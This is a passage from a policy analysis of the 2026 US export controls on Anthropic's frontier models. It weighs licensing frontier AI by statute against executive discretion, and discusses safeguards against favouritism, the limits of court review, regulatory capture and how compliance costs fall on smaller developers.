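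The administration had a reasonable case for acting quickly. The warning it received came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the flaw. Attackers could have used the same technique while officials spent months writing a regulation. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The government lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Several bills in Congress would give officials a similar emergency power.

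Kessler's testimony makes it harder to call the framework voluntary, because it gives developers reason to expect an export order if they refuse. A congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June order.

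Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

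### An argument against licensing, or against licensing without law?

The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together amount to one, and that Congress never explicitly authorised it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary licensing regime, and objects that nobody knows what a company must do to get a licence. It adds that even administration officials don't seem to know which safety standards would make them comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

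An aircraft manufacturer can design a wing to meet a published standard, but an AI developer has no such standard to prepare evidence for. Because of this uncertainty, the developer may test too little and lose weeks after launch, or hold back a model that officials would have accepted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

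Some critics of the June order therefore want a proper licensing law. Rozenshtein argues that if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a procedure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports a power to block unsafe releases but calls the administration's system "the worst version" of licensing. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

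The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if a company can't earn anything from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand concessions in return for approval. The first demands might serve the public, but later ones might concern what the model may say about politics.

A statute could correct most of what went wrong in June. It would go through ordinary lawmaking, and it could require published standards, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal. But the James Madison Institute's objection would still apply, because a company with billions of dollars depending on an official's approval will want to please that official.

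Rejecting a licensing law doesn't remove that leverage either. No licensing law applied to Anthropic or OpenAI, yet officials still decided when the public could use their models. Nor would a new law necessarily stop the Commerce Department from sending another export order, even to a licensed developer. The Center for American Progress therefore wants the same safeguards to apply whichever legal authority a president uses. The episode is stronger evidence against controlling releases without a licensing law than against licensing itself, but it also suggests how officials might use any discretion that a statute left them.

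### Safeguards against favouritism

The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI when it sent the June letter. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export controls.

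How officials treated GPT-5.6 is some evidence that they were not only punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI could negotiate a limited release in advance, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials treated the companies differently because of their models, their conduct or politics.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Main doubt |
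|---|---|---|
| Fixed grounds for blocking a model | Officials block a model for political reasons | A new danger may fall outside the list, and officials must still judge how much risk is too much |
| Published criteria and written reasons | Developers have to guess what officials want | Details of a hacking test could help attackers, or let developers train models to pass it |
| Equal treatment of developers | Officials favour one company | There are so few developers and releases that bias is hard to prove |
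| A time limit on emergency restrictions | A temporary order becomes permanent | The danger may last longer than the limit, and officials may simply renew the order |
| Court review | Officials act arbitrarily or in retaliation | Judges often defer to the government on national security, and a case can outlast a model's commercial life |
| Congressional override | A president ignores public objections | Congress acts slowly and would normally need to pass a law, which the president could veto |

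Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how uncertain court review can be. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

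By then the dispute had lasted since February, longer than a frontier model usually remains among the most capable. A judge can suspend an order within days, but may hesitate when the government presents classified evidence of a threat. Court review is therefore more useful if the law specifies the grounds for blocking a model, because the judge can then check the government's reasons against them.

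### Regulatory capture

Companies can also gain power from licensing. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping out their rivals. In October 2025 Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53. The law's heaviest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

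Anthropic's framework for federal law would cover only a few very large developers, including Anthropic itself. A startup that sells a legal assistant built on someone else's model would not have to comply. This does not prove what Anthropic's motives are, but Sacks's charge fits a plan like ControlAI's much better, because that plan would require licences for applications and fairly small data centres.

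The burden could still be very unequal among the companies covered. No one knows what a licence for a frontier model would cost, but Rogers's figure of $75 million for the strictest device approval can serve as an illustration. If a developer released four models a year, it would pay

4 × $75 million = $300 million

A cost of $300 million is 1 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $30 billion a year on research, but 30 per cent for one that spends $1 billion. Anthropic's framework would begin to apply at $1 billion of annual research spending, regardless of revenue. Waiting for approval would also hurt the smaller company more if it had no older model to bring in money.

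A growing company would face this cost suddenly. Suppose it spends less than $1 billion on research and has $499 million in AI revenue. Another $2 million in sales would take it over the limit and could cost it $300 million a year. The company might avoid training a larger model, rent one from a licensed competitor, or sell itself to that competitor. Established companies would then face less competition, even though the law treated everyone equally. They would also have experience with the procedure, which Rogers found to be an important advantage for medical devices.

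Legislators could reduce this effect by charging fees in proportion to revenue or by having government laboratories run a new applicant's first tests. Neither measure would change the safety standard. Giving new firms an extra year to comply would also help them, but a dangerous model could be in use without a licence during that year.

Approval can also help a newcomer. The FDA's defenders, cited by Rogers, argue that approval gives buyers confidence and so encourages new companies to enter. A hospital might buy a model from an unknown developer if government scientists had tested it. A law can also be costly without being the industry's idea. Peltzman, a severe critic of the 1962 law, concluded that it had not hurt drug companies but was hard to explain as a disguised cartel.

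Regulatory capture alone doesn't explain the events of 2026 either. Altman had asked for licences in 2023 but later opposed them, although by then OpenAI was one of the companies most able to afford one. Days after Amodei called for a power to block dangerous models, the government forced his company, Anthropic, to withdraw its two best models. Anthropic had not gained a friendly regulator, though it may have been trying to. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI, defended the government for taking one of those dangers seriously.

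Just Security describes how large companies could benefit from early access to new models, regardless of compliance costs. The June order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Those developers and officials then decide who gets the newest models early. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies and seek to become trusted partners, which is easier for a large bank than for a small software company. A partner could repair its systems or build a new product before its competitors had seen the model.

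The order instructs the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools, including the covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. That could spread the defensive benefits well beyond the largest companies, but it would not help a startup that competes with a trusted partner. Such a startup could at least apply for the same access if the government published its criteria for choosing partners.
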